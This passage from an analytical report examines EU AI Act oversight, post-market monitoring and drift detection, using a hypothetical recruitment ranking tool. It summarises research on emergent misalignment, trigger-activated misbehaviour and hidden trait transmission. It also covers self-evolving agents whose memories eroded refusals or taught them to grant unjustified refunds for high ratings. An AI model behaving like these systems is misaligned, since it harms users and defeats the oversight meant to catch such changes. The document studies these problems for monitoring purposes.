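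Article 26 gives deployers no right to refuse an update or demand a rollback. The chain can disregard the tool's rankings or switch it off, but it cannot insist on keeping the April model. Refusing an update could put the chain in breach, because deployers must follow the instructions for use, which may require the current version. Article 20 leaves the choice of remedy to the provider, which could restore an earlier model, retrain the current one or withdraw the tool. The Act does not expressly require the provider to keep old weights, and a rollback is impossible without them.

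A contract could fill these gaps. The chain might negotiate two weeks' notice of each release, the right to stay on the previous version for a month, and a rollback within one working day if the results for any age group move beyond an agreed limit. But if customers could refuse updates, the provider would have to maintain several versions, and some customers would keep faulty ones. Customers would still have to accept updates that correct a breach.

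The Act does not require a provider to have a written agreement with deployers. Article 25(4) does require one with companies that supply components for the provider's system, so that the provider gets the information and technical access it needs to comply. The 2026 amendment added fines for breaching this rule. Deployers depend on the provider in much the same way. A large retail chain may be able to negotiate good terms, but a shop with twelve employees will probably have to accept the provider's standard ones.

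### The provider's monitoring system

Article 72 requires the provider to monitor the tool after launch by "actively and systematically" collecting and analysing data on its performance throughout its lifetime (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 72 Post-Market Monitoring by Providers and Post-Market Monitoring Plan*). The provider uses this data to evaluate whether the system still complies with the Act's requirements, including human oversight. The provider therefore has to check both how the June model performs and whether an overseer can still understand and control it.

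Recital 155 of the AI Act calls post-market monitoring "key" to dealing with the risks of systems that continue to learn. Under the recital, providers should also analyse, where relevant, how their system interacts with others. In Schnurr's hospital example, a provider that knows its system's risk estimates set another system's alarm thresholds should therefore check whether an update makes those thresholds unsafe.

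The weak point in monitoring is the supply of data from deployers to providers. Article 72 refers to data that deployers "may" provide, and Article 26 requires them to inform providers only "where relevant". Neither article clearly requires deployers to send regular figures. The ranking tool's provider receives shortlists every month because it trains on them, but it needs the chain's help to break them down by age and to find out who was hired.

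Data protection law makes this exchange easier for age than for characteristics such as ethnic origin and health, which are special categories of personal data subject to stricter rules. A new Article 4a allows deployers of high-risk systems to use special-category data, exceptionally and under safeguards, to detect and correct bias. It mentions cases in which outputs influence later inputs. One condition is that no other party may receive or access the data. If the chain found a shift by ethnic origin instead of age, it could tell the provider about the shift but could not rely on Article 4a to send the underlying records, so the provider would have to look for the cause without them. Article 4a also states that it does not oblige deployers to check for bias.

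The original text, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter IX* page, required the European Commission to adopt a binding template for the monitoring plan, with a list of required elements, by 2 February 2026. The amendment instead gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance with a voluntary template. The plan itself is still compulsory and part of the technical documentation.

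The legislators wanted to let providers tailor monitoring to their own organisation. This flexibility has some value for learning systems, because a tool that changes monthly needs more frequent checks than one that stays fixed. But a binding template could have required every provider of a recruitment tool to check results by age and sex after each retraining. Without that requirement, the ranking tool's provider can leave age out of its plan, and probably nobody outside the company will look at the plan before launch. The guidance is due only four months before the tool goes on sale.

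### Investigation and correction

Once the provider receives the monitoring figures, it can no longer claim ignorance. Under Article 20, a provider that has reason to consider its system non-compliant must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall it. If the system presents a risk, the provider must also investigate the causes, "in collaboration with the reporting deployer, where applicable", and inform the authority.

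The Act does most here to combine the chain's evidence with the provider's. The chain can supply ages and outcomes, and the provider can run the same applications through all six models. They might find that the shift began with the April model, which had learned to mark down applications that used an old name for a vocational qualification. The provider could then remove that feature, retrain the model and test it on applications from people of different ages.

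However, the collaboration starts late because it depends on the provider learning of a risk, and Article 20 refers to a deployer that has already reported one. The Act has no similar rule for routine joint reviews, in which the companies might have found the shift in April.

### Reporting a serious incident

Article 73 requires providers to report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority. These include breaches of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) interprets this as covering only breaches that interfere significantly with such rights on a large scale. One of its examples is a recruitment system that excludes candidates because of their ethnicity or gender. The example does not mention age, but the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights also prohibits age discrimination.

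The ranking tool doesn't exclude anyone, but an applicant ranked 150th may have little chance of reaching a recruiter. Under the draft, indirect causes count, including when an employer considers only the candidates a system has let through. It is harder to judge whether the scale is large enough, because the chain knows only about its own applicants. The provider can find out whether the same model has affected people at fifty other employers.

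The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in performance, and a malfunction as a failure to perform as intended or as the technical documentation states. A provider could therefore argue that a fall in performance within its permitted range is neither, because it planned and documented the change. If so, a wide range would reduce incident reports as well as new conformity assessments. The argument is open to challenge because the draft also lists misclassifications as examples, with no exception for planned changes. It fails in this case because the plan set no range for age.

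The draft excludes incidents that result from users' unexpected errors, so a provider might also blame the recruiters. But a company that chooses to train a model on recruiters' decisions should expect some of them to be wrong.

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must inform the provider immediately, which the draft guidance interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, its duties under Article 73 pass to the deployer. The deployer would then have to report and investigate the incident, even if it cannot inspect the model.

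The provider normally has up to 15 days to report. RGPD's *Article 73 Reporting of serious incidents* page shows that this period can start when the deployer becomes aware of the incident, so if the chain recognises it on 20 June, the report is due by 5 July. The limit falls to two days for a widespread infringement, which involves harm across several member states. The two-day limit could apply here if the provider supplies the same model to employers in many countries, although the draft's examples of shared interests are public health, the environment and democratic institutions.

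The next retraining is due on 1 July, within the 15-day period. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that may affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft applies this to software updates and to overwriting training data. Routine retraining or a rollback could therefore destroy evidence, even though Article 20 requires immediate correction. The provider can satisfy both articles by saving the June model, its training data and the logs, telling the authority what it plans to do, and then restoring the older model. It does not need the authority's permission.

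The Act set a deadline of 2 August 2025 for the guidance, but the European Commission published the draft only on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latvijas Banka's *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence* page still listed it as a draft after the July 2026 amendments.

Sources also differ on when the reporting duty starts. The *Article 73* page on artificialintelligenceact.eu gives 2 August 2026, while Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, gives 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. The amendment postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk but set no new starting date for Article 73. The later date makes more sense because the duty covers only high-risk systems, so it has little to apply to until those rules take effect.

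### What the authority can do

A market surveillance authority with sufficient reason to think the tool presents a risk must evaluate it. If the tool does not comply, the authority must require correction, withdrawal or recall. If the company responsible fails to act, the authority can provisionally restrict or prohibit the tool, according to the European Commission's *Article 79* page. CMS, a law firm, notes that authorities can also demand action against a compliant system that presents a risk. That power would be useful if the provider had met every requirement and the tool still disadvantaged older people.

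Only the authority can demand evidence from both the deployer and the provider. Deployers must cooperate with it, and under certain conditions it can obtain the provider's training data and source code. The amended Article 77 also lets national equality bodies request documentation through the authority. An equality body that received complaints from older applicants could therefore ask for the provider's test results, which the applicants could not easily get themselves.

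Speed is the main difficulty. The authority usually depends on somebody else to report a problem, and Article 79 gives companies up to 15 working days to correct a fault once the authority has found it. If the model is retrained monthly, recruiters could already be using the August version by the time the authority finishes evaluating the June one. The authority therefore needs the provider to keep each version until the evaluation is finished.

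The 2026 amendment gives the European Commission's AI Office an express power to order companies to retain data and documents. But the AI Office supervises only certain systems, such as those a company builds on its own general-purpose model. A national authority supervises the ranking tool, and the amendment added no such power for that authority.

### Liability for learned behaviour

The Product Liability Directive (Directive (EU) 2024/2853) gives manufacturers a financial reason to monitor their products, because it makes them liable for damage that a defective product causes, even if they were not at fault. It expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, so it will cover the ranking tool.

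Under Article 7 of the Directive, a court deciding whether a product is defective must consider the effect of any ability it has to keep learning after sale. According to a recital, a manufacturer who designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm.

The Directive also extends the period for which manufacturers are responsible for a product's condition. A manufacturer can normally avoid liability by showing that the defect probably did not exist when the product went on sale. That defence is not available if the defect comes from software, an update or a missing safety update within the manufacturer's control. A manufacturer has control if it can supply updates. For example, if a smart insulin pump gradually learned to give too much insulin, its manufacturer could not avoid liability by proving that the pump was safe when it was sold.

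This gives the manufacturer a reason to monitor, because it is liable for drift it fails to notice as well as drift it ignores. Under the Directive, courts can order the manufacturer to disclose evidence. If it refuses, they must presume that the product is defective unless it proves otherwise. If an owner does not install a safety update that the manufacturer has supplied, the manufacturer should not be liable for the missing update.

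Products sold before the cut-off date can also come under the Directive. According to another recital, a product that changes substantially through continuous learning counts as newly placed on the market at the time of the change.

For the ranking tool, however, the Directive gives almost no incentive. It covers death, personal injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property and loss of data. Discrimination and purely financial loss do not create liability by themselves. A 58-year-old who misses out on a job because of the June model has no claim against the provider under the Directive unless this also causes one of the kinds of damage it covers.

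That applicant's clearest claim is against the chain. Directive 2000/78/EC prohibits unjustified age discrimination in recruitment. Once an applicant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the employer must prove there was none. To do so, the chain would need to explain how the June model scored people, and the provider has that information. The chain can recover its losses from the provider only if their contract or national law allows it. The chain therefore has a strong legal reason to watch for age discrimination, while the provider, which can correct the model, has much less to lose in damages.

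### Whether these duties fill the gaps in Article 14

Article 14 does not specify when the provider must update the overseer's knowledge, or who must undo a change that the overseer cannot. A defender of the Act can point out that other articles cover much of this. Article 72 requires the provider to check continuously that the system complies with the Act, including Article 14. If the overseer can no longer follow the tool, Article 20 requires the provider to correct the problem. The chain must suspend the tool if it presents a risk, even if the provider disagrees, and the authority can overrule both. On this view, dividing the work is sensible because an employer should not have to understand model weights and a software company should not run the employer's recruitment.

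The opposing case is that these duties all depend on somebody noticing the problem, and no single company has what it needs to notice it. The provider chooses what to measure and writes the instructions that guide the chain's monitoring. The chain does not have to send the provider regular figures by age, and the provider is not expressly required to announce each new model. If neither looks at age, both may believe they have complied while older applicants continue to lose places. The chain can later blame the instructions it followed, and the provider can blame the chain for never sending the data.

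The defender is right that after 20 June the Act specifies who must report, investigate and correct, and that the chain can stop using the tool without the provider's consent. The critic is also right that nobody had a clear duty to look for the shift in the months before, when it was growing. Closing that gap would take little more than a model version on every ranking, a note with each release and a monthly exchange of results by age group.

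The European Commission could recommend this without new legislation. The 2026 amendment added Article 26 to the provisions on which the Commission must issue guidelines, so it will have to explain what it expects deployers to monitor.

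## Detecting drift by measurement

In June, the retail chain's overseer counted the older applicants in top-20 places and found that their share had fallen. Regular counts would have revealed this sooner, but such counts cannot reveal some kinds of drift. A provider can measure some changes before putting a new model into use. Others take a year or more to detect because detecting them requires knowing true outcomes, such as whether a patient had a disease or whether an applicant would have been good at the job.

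### Types of drift

Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, distinguish three changes in the data that a model works on:

- Covariate shift is a change in the inputs while the relation between inputs and outcomes stays the same. The retail chain might open stores near universities and get more applications from students, although a given CV is as good a guide to ability as before.
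- Label shift is a change in how common each outcome is, while cases with the same outcome look the same as before. Flu becomes more common in winter, but a patient with flu has the same symptoms as in summer.
- Concept drift is a change in the relation between inputs and outcomes. Fluent letters became a weaker sign of ability once applicants could get a chatbot to write them.

Real changes often combine these types. Chatbots also made fluent letters more common, for example, which is a change in the inputs.

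The definitions assume that the model stays the same. In a system that keeps learning, the model can change too, so the same application can get a different score.

| What changes | What to compare | Are true outcomes necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | This month's applications and January's | No |
| How common each outcome is | The share of suitable applicants now and in January | Yes, though a model's outputs can give an estimate |
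| The relation between inputs and outcomes | How similar applicants turned out now and in January | Yes |
| The system | The old and new models' scores for the same applications | No, except to tell whether the new scores are better |

Pure concept drift is impossible to detect without data on outcomes. Suppose a locked ranking tool receives the same mix of applications as in January and gives them the same scores, but applicants with fluent letters now do worse in the job. Comparing the applications and scores with January's would not reveal the problem.

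Some methods estimate a model's performance without outcomes. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) presents one that looks for disagreement between plausible versions of a model on new cases. It has statistical guarantees that it will catch harmful changes and seldom raise an alarm over harmless ones, but only under certain assumptions. Any assumptions that support such guarantees have to exclude pure concept drift.

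### Comparing samples, control charts and fixed tests

A two-sample test checks whether recent data differs from earlier data by more than chance would explain. For the ranking tool, it could work like this:

1. The provider takes 200 applications from January and 200 from June, and turns each into a list of numbers.
2. It calculates how far apart the two groups are. A common measure, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the groups' averages after a transformation that also brings out differences in spread and shape.
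3. It mixes all 400 applications, divides them at random into two groups of 200, and calculates the distance again. It does this 999 times.
4. If only nine of the random distances are at least as large as the real one, the p-value is (1 + 9) ÷ (1 + 999), or 1%. A difference this large would rarely arise by chance.

The test works on inputs or outputs, so it doesn't need true outcomes. It also gives no indication of whether the change matters.

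A sequential control chart adds up small deviations as they arrive, which suits gradual drift. The most common type is the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, which dates from 1954. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) gives the usual formula:

Uᵢ = max(0, Uᵢ₋₁ + Xᵢ − μ₀ − K)

Here Uᵢ is the running total after period *i*, Xᵢ is the new measurement, μ₀ is its expected value, and K is an allowance for ordinary variation. The chart raises an alarm when the total reaches a threshold, H.

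Suppose a hospital ward uses an AI system to detect a serious infection, and 20 patients a month turn out to have it. The system has had a sensitivity of 90%, so the staff expect it to miss two cases a month. They set K at 0.5 and H at 4.

| Month | Missed cases | Change | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | +0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | −0.5 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 | +0.5 | 2 |
| 5 | 5 | +2.5 | 4.5 (alarm) |

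With these settings, the chart would raise a false alarm about once every 44 months on average if sensitivity stayed at 90%. If sensitivity fell to 85%, the alarm would come after about seven months on average. Lowering H would shorten that delay but cause more false alarms.

Re-running a fixed test set after each update is the most direct way to detect a change in the system itself. Because both models score the same cases, the provider can compare them case by case, which can detect smaller changes than comparing results from separate test sets. Suppose the January model agrees with the expert panel on 1,800 of the 2,000 test applications and the June model on 1,760. If each model had scored a different set of 2,000 applications, the difference of 40 would be only about twice the typical chance variation. But if a case-by-case comparison shows that June's result is worse on 80 applications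 and better on 40, typical chance variation is about 11 (the square root of 120), so the same difference is strong evidence of a decline.

The provider can do this before it releases the June model, but a fixed set cannot reveal that applicants or jobs have changed.

### How long detection takes

Instead of using a control chart, the ward could collect enough cases for a single test of whether sensitivity has fallen from 90% to 85%. A common choice is to accept a 5% risk of a false alarm and an 80% chance, or power, of detecting a real fall. The usual formula, from NIST's *Sample sizes required*, a page in the US standards agency's statistics handbook, then gives the number of confirmed positive cases:

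n = ((1.96 × √(0.90 × 0.10) + 0.84 × √(0.85 × 0.15)) ÷ 0.05)² ≈ 316

The figure 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% power. The square roots measure how much results vary by chance, and 0.05 is the size of the fall. At 20 confirmed cases a month, the ward would need nearly 16 months and would still have a one-in-five chance of missing the fall. Larger falls take much less time to detect.

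| Sensitivity falls from 90% to | Confirmed cases | Months at 20 cases a month |
|---|---|---|
| 85% | 316 | 16 |
| 80% | 86 | 4 |
| 75% | 41 | 2 |

The ward could save some time by testing only for a fall, which would take 253 cases, or just under 13 months. All these figures hold only if the ward knows the original 90% exactly. If it had to estimate the 90% from an earlier sample of the same size, it would need about 686 cases in each period.

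Few hospitals would wait 16 months before looking at the results, but looking repeatedly increases the risk of a false alarm. According to *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has a 14% risk if researchers run it five times as data accumulates, 19% if they run it ten times and 25% if they run it twenty times. The ward could compensate by requiring stronger evidence at each look, but it would then need more cases. A control chart avoids part of this problem because its threshold already allows for repeated looks. Its seven-month delay is an average, so some falls would take much longer to trigger an alarm.

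Detection takes much longer for small subgroups. If patients over 80 account for four of the 20 monthly cases, the ward needs 79 months to detect the same fall for them. If it tests five such groups and limits the risk of a false alarm to 1% for each, to keep the overall risk near 5%, it needs 461 cases per group, which takes more than nine years. Dolin and colleagues describe finding the worst-affected subgroups and detecting gradual decline within them as unsolved problems.

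*KAISEN* (2026) tested CUSUM charts on clinical risk models, using a measure of how unequally errors affect different groups. Across 48 runs with three alarm thresholds, no threshold detected the drift in every run. Stricter thresholds gave fewer false alarms but missed the drift in more runs. The average detection delay can make strict thresholds look better than they are because it excludes runs with no alarm. The paper recommends no default threshold because the right one depends on the local population and how harmful a delay would be.

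Retraining adds a problem that changing the threshold cannot fix. If the ward's supplier released a new model every month, the 316 cases would come from 16 different models, and the result would not describe any of them. Dolin and colleagues urge caution about models that update themselves for a similar reason, because it is harder to analyse the performance of a model that keeps changing and to find the cause of a fault. Without a separate test, such a model may also adapt to random noise and lose accuracy unnoticed.

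Ward staff eventually learn which patients had the infection, but the ranking tool's provider has outcomes only for people the employer hires. Suppose the chain fills 100 vacancies a month and 90% of new employees pass a six-month probation. Detecting a fall to 85% would take results from 316 people, which would require just over three months of hiring and then six months for the last of them to finish probation. By then the provider would have replaced the model nine times. It would still not know how many good applicants the tool had ranked too low.

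Radiology has a similar gap when an AI system reports normal X-rays without a doctor. *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* suggests that radiologists read a random selection of the X-rays the system marked as normal. Recruiters could likewise review the randomly chosen applications that weaken the ranking tool's feedback loop. Their opinion is only a substitute for the true outcome, but it is available within days.

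### Experiments on medical images

Much of the experimental evidence on drift detection comes from medical imaging. *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data* (Kore, Abbasi Bavil and colleagues, 2024), an early large study, used 239,235 chest X-rays from a hospital group in Mississauga, Canada. The images dated from 2016 to 2020, which included the arrival of COVID-19. The researchers used a model to identify 14 conditions and compared two ways of detecting drift.

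One method tracked the model's performance, using a standard measure of how well it ranks patients with a condition above those without it. That measure hardly changed when the COVID-19 pandemic began, although the change in the X-rays was obvious to radiologists. Another method, a two-sample test on the images and the model's outputs, detected both the arrival of COVID-19 and the end of the first wave, but with a delay.

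The researchers also simulated changes by adding patients of a particular type to a sample. With samples of 4,000 images, the test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed a 30% increase to detect a change in patients aged 65 and over. Kore and colleagues could not explain the difference. Being less sensitive to changes among older patients would be a serious weakness in a system meant to protect older people.

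When Kore and colleagues added male patients, the test needed a 40% increase to detect the change with 4,000 images and never detected it with 500. A small radiology department may need months to collect 4,000 X-rays. Kore and colleagues suggest using such tests to decide when to pay experts to label new cases, not to replace labelling.

Detecting a change does not show that it is harmful. In *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?*, Badea, Rotaru and colleagues (2026) tested this with two public chest X-ray models and 30 artificial changes to the images, such as blur, noise and lower contrast. A monitor that compared the models' internal representations of the images raised an alarm in 97% of cases, and one that compared their raw outputs for five conditions did so in 52%.

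They then altered the internal representations in a way that mathematically could not affect any output. The first monitor raised an alarm all six times, and the output monitor never did. The first monitor had correctly detected a change, but the change did not affect any patient.

No monitor was best for every kind of harm. A shift in the average predicted probability best indicated whether the probabilities had become less accurate. But that shift was worse than assuming the average loss for predicting how well the model could still tell sick patients from healthy ones. The monitor of internal representations predicted this best.

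Both models fell short of the quality standard the researchers had set in advance, and the changes to the images were simulated. However, the alarms over harmless internal changes also occurred with two further models that met their own preset standard. A provider that retrains every month should therefore monitor scores as well as internal representations, since retraining can alter the representations even when applicants' scores stay the same.

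*Scalable Drift Monitoring in Medical Imaging AI* (2024) supports treating a drift alarm as a reason to investigate. When its drift score left the normal range, performance became less predictable but did not always fall, and for some conditions it improved.

Monitoring in daily use can be manageable. *Clinical Validation and Post-Implementation Performance Monitoring of a Neural Network-Assisted Approach* describes a laboratory that uses AI to look for remaining leukaemia cells. In six months of 2024, 26 of its 874 samples triggered an alert. The laboratory would declare drift only if at least five samples on one day deviated in the same direction. That never happened, and most of the alerts came from unusual individual cases.

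Simply counting a system's outputs can also help detect drift. In the study *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, a change in the type of X-ray machine doubled the share of women whom the AI system would have called back for further tests. A clinic could notice that increase within weeks, long before it knew which women had cancer.

But monitoring depends on keeping the data. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, a feasibility study in radiology, reports monitoring of inputs and outputs for only one of two sites, because the system deleted the other site's raw data after 30 days, before the researchers had extracted it.

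Many hospitals do no such monitoring. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* cites a national sample in which 58.1% of US hospitals monitored AI systems after introducing them in 2024, most without continuous drift detection. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

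### Language models

The ranking tool produces a number for each applicant, so what to measure is fairly clear. A language model is harder to measure because it can answer the same question acceptably in many ways, and can behave badly in ways nobody thought to test. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a NIST report based on three workshops and 87 papers, reports that practitioners often lack reliable correct answers to compare outputs with. Workshop participants also called for baselines and for thresholds that would trigger a correction.

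A provider can measure specific behaviours before and after an update. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) reports on a model that recommended urgent care in 29.0% of test answers before fine-tuning and 10.8% afterwards. When the researchers restored the internal activity of a single layer, the rate rose to 22.6%, which suggests that part of the change arose there. They did not test intermediate versions, so they could not tell when in training the change began. They present the drop as evidence for deciding whether the update was a substantial modification under the EU AI Act, but note that the Act sets no numerical threshold.

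That comparison worked because somebody had chosen to measure advice about urgent care. Narrow training can also change behaviour that seems unrelated to the training task. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security flaws. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as expected. But it also gave harmful answers to 20% of a set of unrelated questions, for example claiming that AI should enslave humans. The original model never did this. With the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. The researchers call this emergent misalignment and first reported it in 2025.

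This effect did not appear after training on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. The apparent intention behind the examples therefore seems to matter, as well as their content.

The most troubling finding for monitoring is that a test can easily miss the problem. Some models misbehaved only when the user's message contained a trigger, such as a certain word. Misalignment was also stronger when a question resembled the format of the training data, so a provider that tested only ordinary conversation could underestimate it. Stopping training early was not a simple remedy, because the model's skill at the task and its misalignment did not develop in separate stages.

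Inspecting the training data may not be enough. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model generated sequences of numbers, and researchers removed any that contained numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned. A provider that trains each new model partly on the previous one's outputs could pass on a fault through data that looks harmless.

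These experiments used deliberately bad examples or a deliberately misaligned model, and most work on emergent misalignment has used at least partly synthetic data, so ordinary retraining on users' decisions may not have the same effect. Still, the experiments show that a provider cannot assume a narrow update has only narrow effects, so it should re-run a broad set of tests even after a small update.

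Such effects may be partly predictable. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* that misalignment after narrow fine-tuning was broad but uneven across test questions. The model's internal activity on those questions before fine-tuning helped predict how well aligned its later answers were. A provider might use such predictions to choose which questions to test most thoroughly, but statistical predictions cannot guarantee that the model's answers to the other questions will be safe.

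### Agents that accumulate memory and tools

An agent can change even if its model's weights stay fixed. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025) tested agents that improve themselves by retraining their model, storing memories, making or adopting tools, or rearranging the steps of their work.

In one experiment, a coding agent worked through a set of programming problems three times and summarised the strategies it had used. The researchers then gave it harmful coding requests. It refused 99.4% of them without the summaries and 54.4% with the summaries in its memory. Nobody had attacked the agent or given it harmful material to learn from. Re-running a fixed test on the model alone would have missed the change, so the test must also include the agent's current memory.

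Another experiment simulated a customer service agent over 100 rounds of conversation, with a ten-question safety test every ten rounds. The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, when its safety collapsed. The logs showed that it had recently granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and learned that refunds lead to good ratings. With so few questions per test, the timing is approximate. Still, the collapse was sudden, unlike the gradual loss of safety that the researchers saw in models that trained themselves, and a chart that accumulates small deviations would have had few to add up before round 60.

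Workflow changes were also hard to judge by inspection. An automatic search for a better way to solve coding problems produced a workflow that generates three solutions and combines them. The refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6% under this workflow, even though it looks harmless. The combining step tended to pick the most detailed solution, which was often the most dangerous.

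Simple countermeasures helped only partly. Instructing the coding agent to treat its memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below its original rate. These agents used models from 2025 or earlier, so the exact rates may not apply to current ones. Even so, memory, tools and working methods can each undo safety properties that a provider tested at the start.

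### Whether such changes can be pre-determined

The exception in Article 43(4) covers only changes that the provider determined in advance, which is difficult to do for agents. Nannini and colleagues distinguish three cases. An agent that chooses from a documented list of tools or looks up documents is behaving as designed if the provider foresaw and tested this. Learning that changes the weights may count as a substantial modification unless the initial assessment covered it. The hardest case is emergent drift, for example when an agent's growing memory gradually changes what it does, or when an agent combines its tools to work beyond its documented purpose.

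They also argue that EU product law fits such drift poorly because it treats a modification as a single event. The Blue Guide's test, for example, requires someone to make the changed product available or put it into service, but an agent that changes through its own memory may never be released again.

A provider can decide in advance which parts of an agent may change and how safe the result must be, even though it cannot list every behaviour the agent might pick up. For example, it could allow the agent to store customers' delivery preferences but not strategies for getting good ratings, and require it to refuse at least 97% of a set of harmful requests. This is a reasonable way to apply Article 43(4), but it guards only against changes in the behaviours that the provider tests. As with retraining, planning for the agent to have a memory does not pre-determine what it learns. It could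 still learn to give unjustified refunds, for example.

Enforcing such limits also requires knowing what state the agent was in. If the agent refuses 97 of 100 harmful requests one week and 93 the next, the difference could easily be due to chance, because language models can respond differently to the same request. A provider that has saved the agent's memory, tools and rules from both weeks can repeat the test a thousand times on each version to find out whether its behaviour changed. Nannini and colleagues argue that a provider cannot tell drift from ordinary variation without such records. They therefore recommend saving these components at set intervals, comparing behaviour with the original assessment, and starting a reassessment when drift passes a threshold.

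They also cite a study by Rath, which found that the behaviour of multi-agent systems can get measurably worse, but not at a steady rate. A provider therefore cannot safely estimate next month's drift from last month's.

### What monitoring can establish, and how soon

The time needed for the ranking tool ranges from less than a day to never. The table assumes that the chain fills 100 vacancies a month and uses the same 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power as before.

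| Question | Measurement | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Does the new model score the same people differently? | Old and new scores for a fixed set of applications | Less than a day, before release |
| Has older applicants' share of top-20 places fallen from 14% to 8%? | Age of the applicants in about 230 places | 12 vacancies, or about four days |
| Has that share fallen from 14% to 13%? | Age of the applicants in about 9,300 places | More than four months |
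| Do more new employees fail their probation? | Results for 316 people | More than nine months |
| Would rejected applicants have done better in the job? | None, unless the chain hires some of them | Never |

The figures for top-20 places are optimistic because they are based on the assumption that each place is independent. One vacancy may attract mainly students and another mainly experienced staff, so the chain would need more vacancies to rule out chance.

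Monitoring would therefore have revealed the full fall in older applicants' share within days, but not its first small step. The best way to catch such steps early is to compare each new model with the January one on a fixed set of applications that includes enough older applicants. This comparison would also show that the model was responsible, which a count of live results alone cannot do.

The rollback rule in the ranking tool's change control plan already covers models that go outside a limit. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends separate warning and stop thresholds, and retraining only after an investigation has found the cause. Adding a warning threshold would be useful because staff could check the data before the tool reached a limit.

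For an agent with a memory, the timing of the tests is often a bigger obstacle than the number of cases. A test set of harmful requests already has known right answers, so the provider can run it as often as it likes. But a weekly test would be too slow for an agent that can learn a bad habit from one highly rated refund and repeat it with hundreds of customers the same afternoon. A safer design would hold new memories in a separate store, test the agent with them, and use them with real customers only if the agent passes.

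## Whether human overseers notice changed behaviour

Providers can use tests to detect that a model has changed, but Article 14(4) also relies on a person to spot unexpected performance and intervene. That overseer needs accurate knowledge of when the system errs, a sign that this knowledge is out of date, time to look, and the authority to act. The retail chain's overseer has the authority to switch the ranking tool off, but time is limited, since spending ten minutes on each of the chain's 100 monthly vacancies would take almost 17 hours. Experiments suggest that it is even harder to give overseers accurate knowledge of the system's errors and a sign that those errors have changed.

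### When a more accurate model leads to worse decisions

People who work with an AI system form a mental model of how it behaves and where it fails. Hatherley's *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (2025) explains that they form this mental model through repeated use, so an update can suddenly make it wrong. Gagan Bansal and colleagues tested the effect of such updates in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), which also appeared in a workshop version, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019).

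Participants decided whether objects on an assembly line were defective. An AI system recommended an answer, and participants could accept it or work out the answer themselves at some cost. The system was right 80% of the time, and feedback after each decision let participants learn which objects it tended to get wrong. After 75 of the 150 rounds, the researchers replaced the system with one that was right 85% of the time.

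For some participants, the new system made mistakes only where the old one had, and the joint performance of person and system improved. For others, it also misjudged objects that the old system had judged correctly. Although the system itself had become more accurate, their joint performance fell and settled again only after a period of disruption.

The ranking tool could produce the same result. Suppose the January model gets 200 of every 1,000 applications wrong, all from people who trained abroad. The overseer knows this, checks every application from that group and corrects all the mistakes. The June model gets only 150 wrong, and the table compares two ways those mistakes could be distributed.

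| Model | Mistakes by the tool | Mistakes the overseer corrects | Mistakes that remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| January | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| June, all mistakes on people who trained abroad | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| June, 50 on people who trained abroad and 100 on people with career breaks | 150 | 50 | 100 |

Bansal and colleagues measure compatibility as the share of the old model's correct cases that the new model also gets right. In the last row, the January model judged 800 applications correctly and the June model judges 700 of those correctly, so compatibility is 87.5%. In the middle row it is 100%, provided the remaining mistakes are on the same applications as before.

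A provider can train for compatibility by adding a penalty to the loss, the number that training tries to make as small as possible:

total loss = L + λ × D

Here L is the ordinary loss on all training cases, D is the loss on only the cases that the old model got right, and λ sets the weight of the extra penalty. When λ is zero, compatibility has no effect on training. Raising λ makes training less likely to introduce new mistakes, but it lowers accuracy because it can also prevent a change that would cause one new mistake while fixing several old ones. The researchers simulated updates in three high-stakes domains and found that a developer could choose how much accuracy to trade for compatibility. Training on more data without the penalty made the models more accurate, but compatibility could be surprisingly low.

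A later paper, *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020), tries to improve the trade-off by adapting the penalty to each user. In one of its tests, choosing the best variant for each user improved the trade-off by 12.7% on average, but the gains varied widely, and three of the eight variants made it worse on average. Personalisation would also be awkward for the ranking tool because every customer gets the same version.

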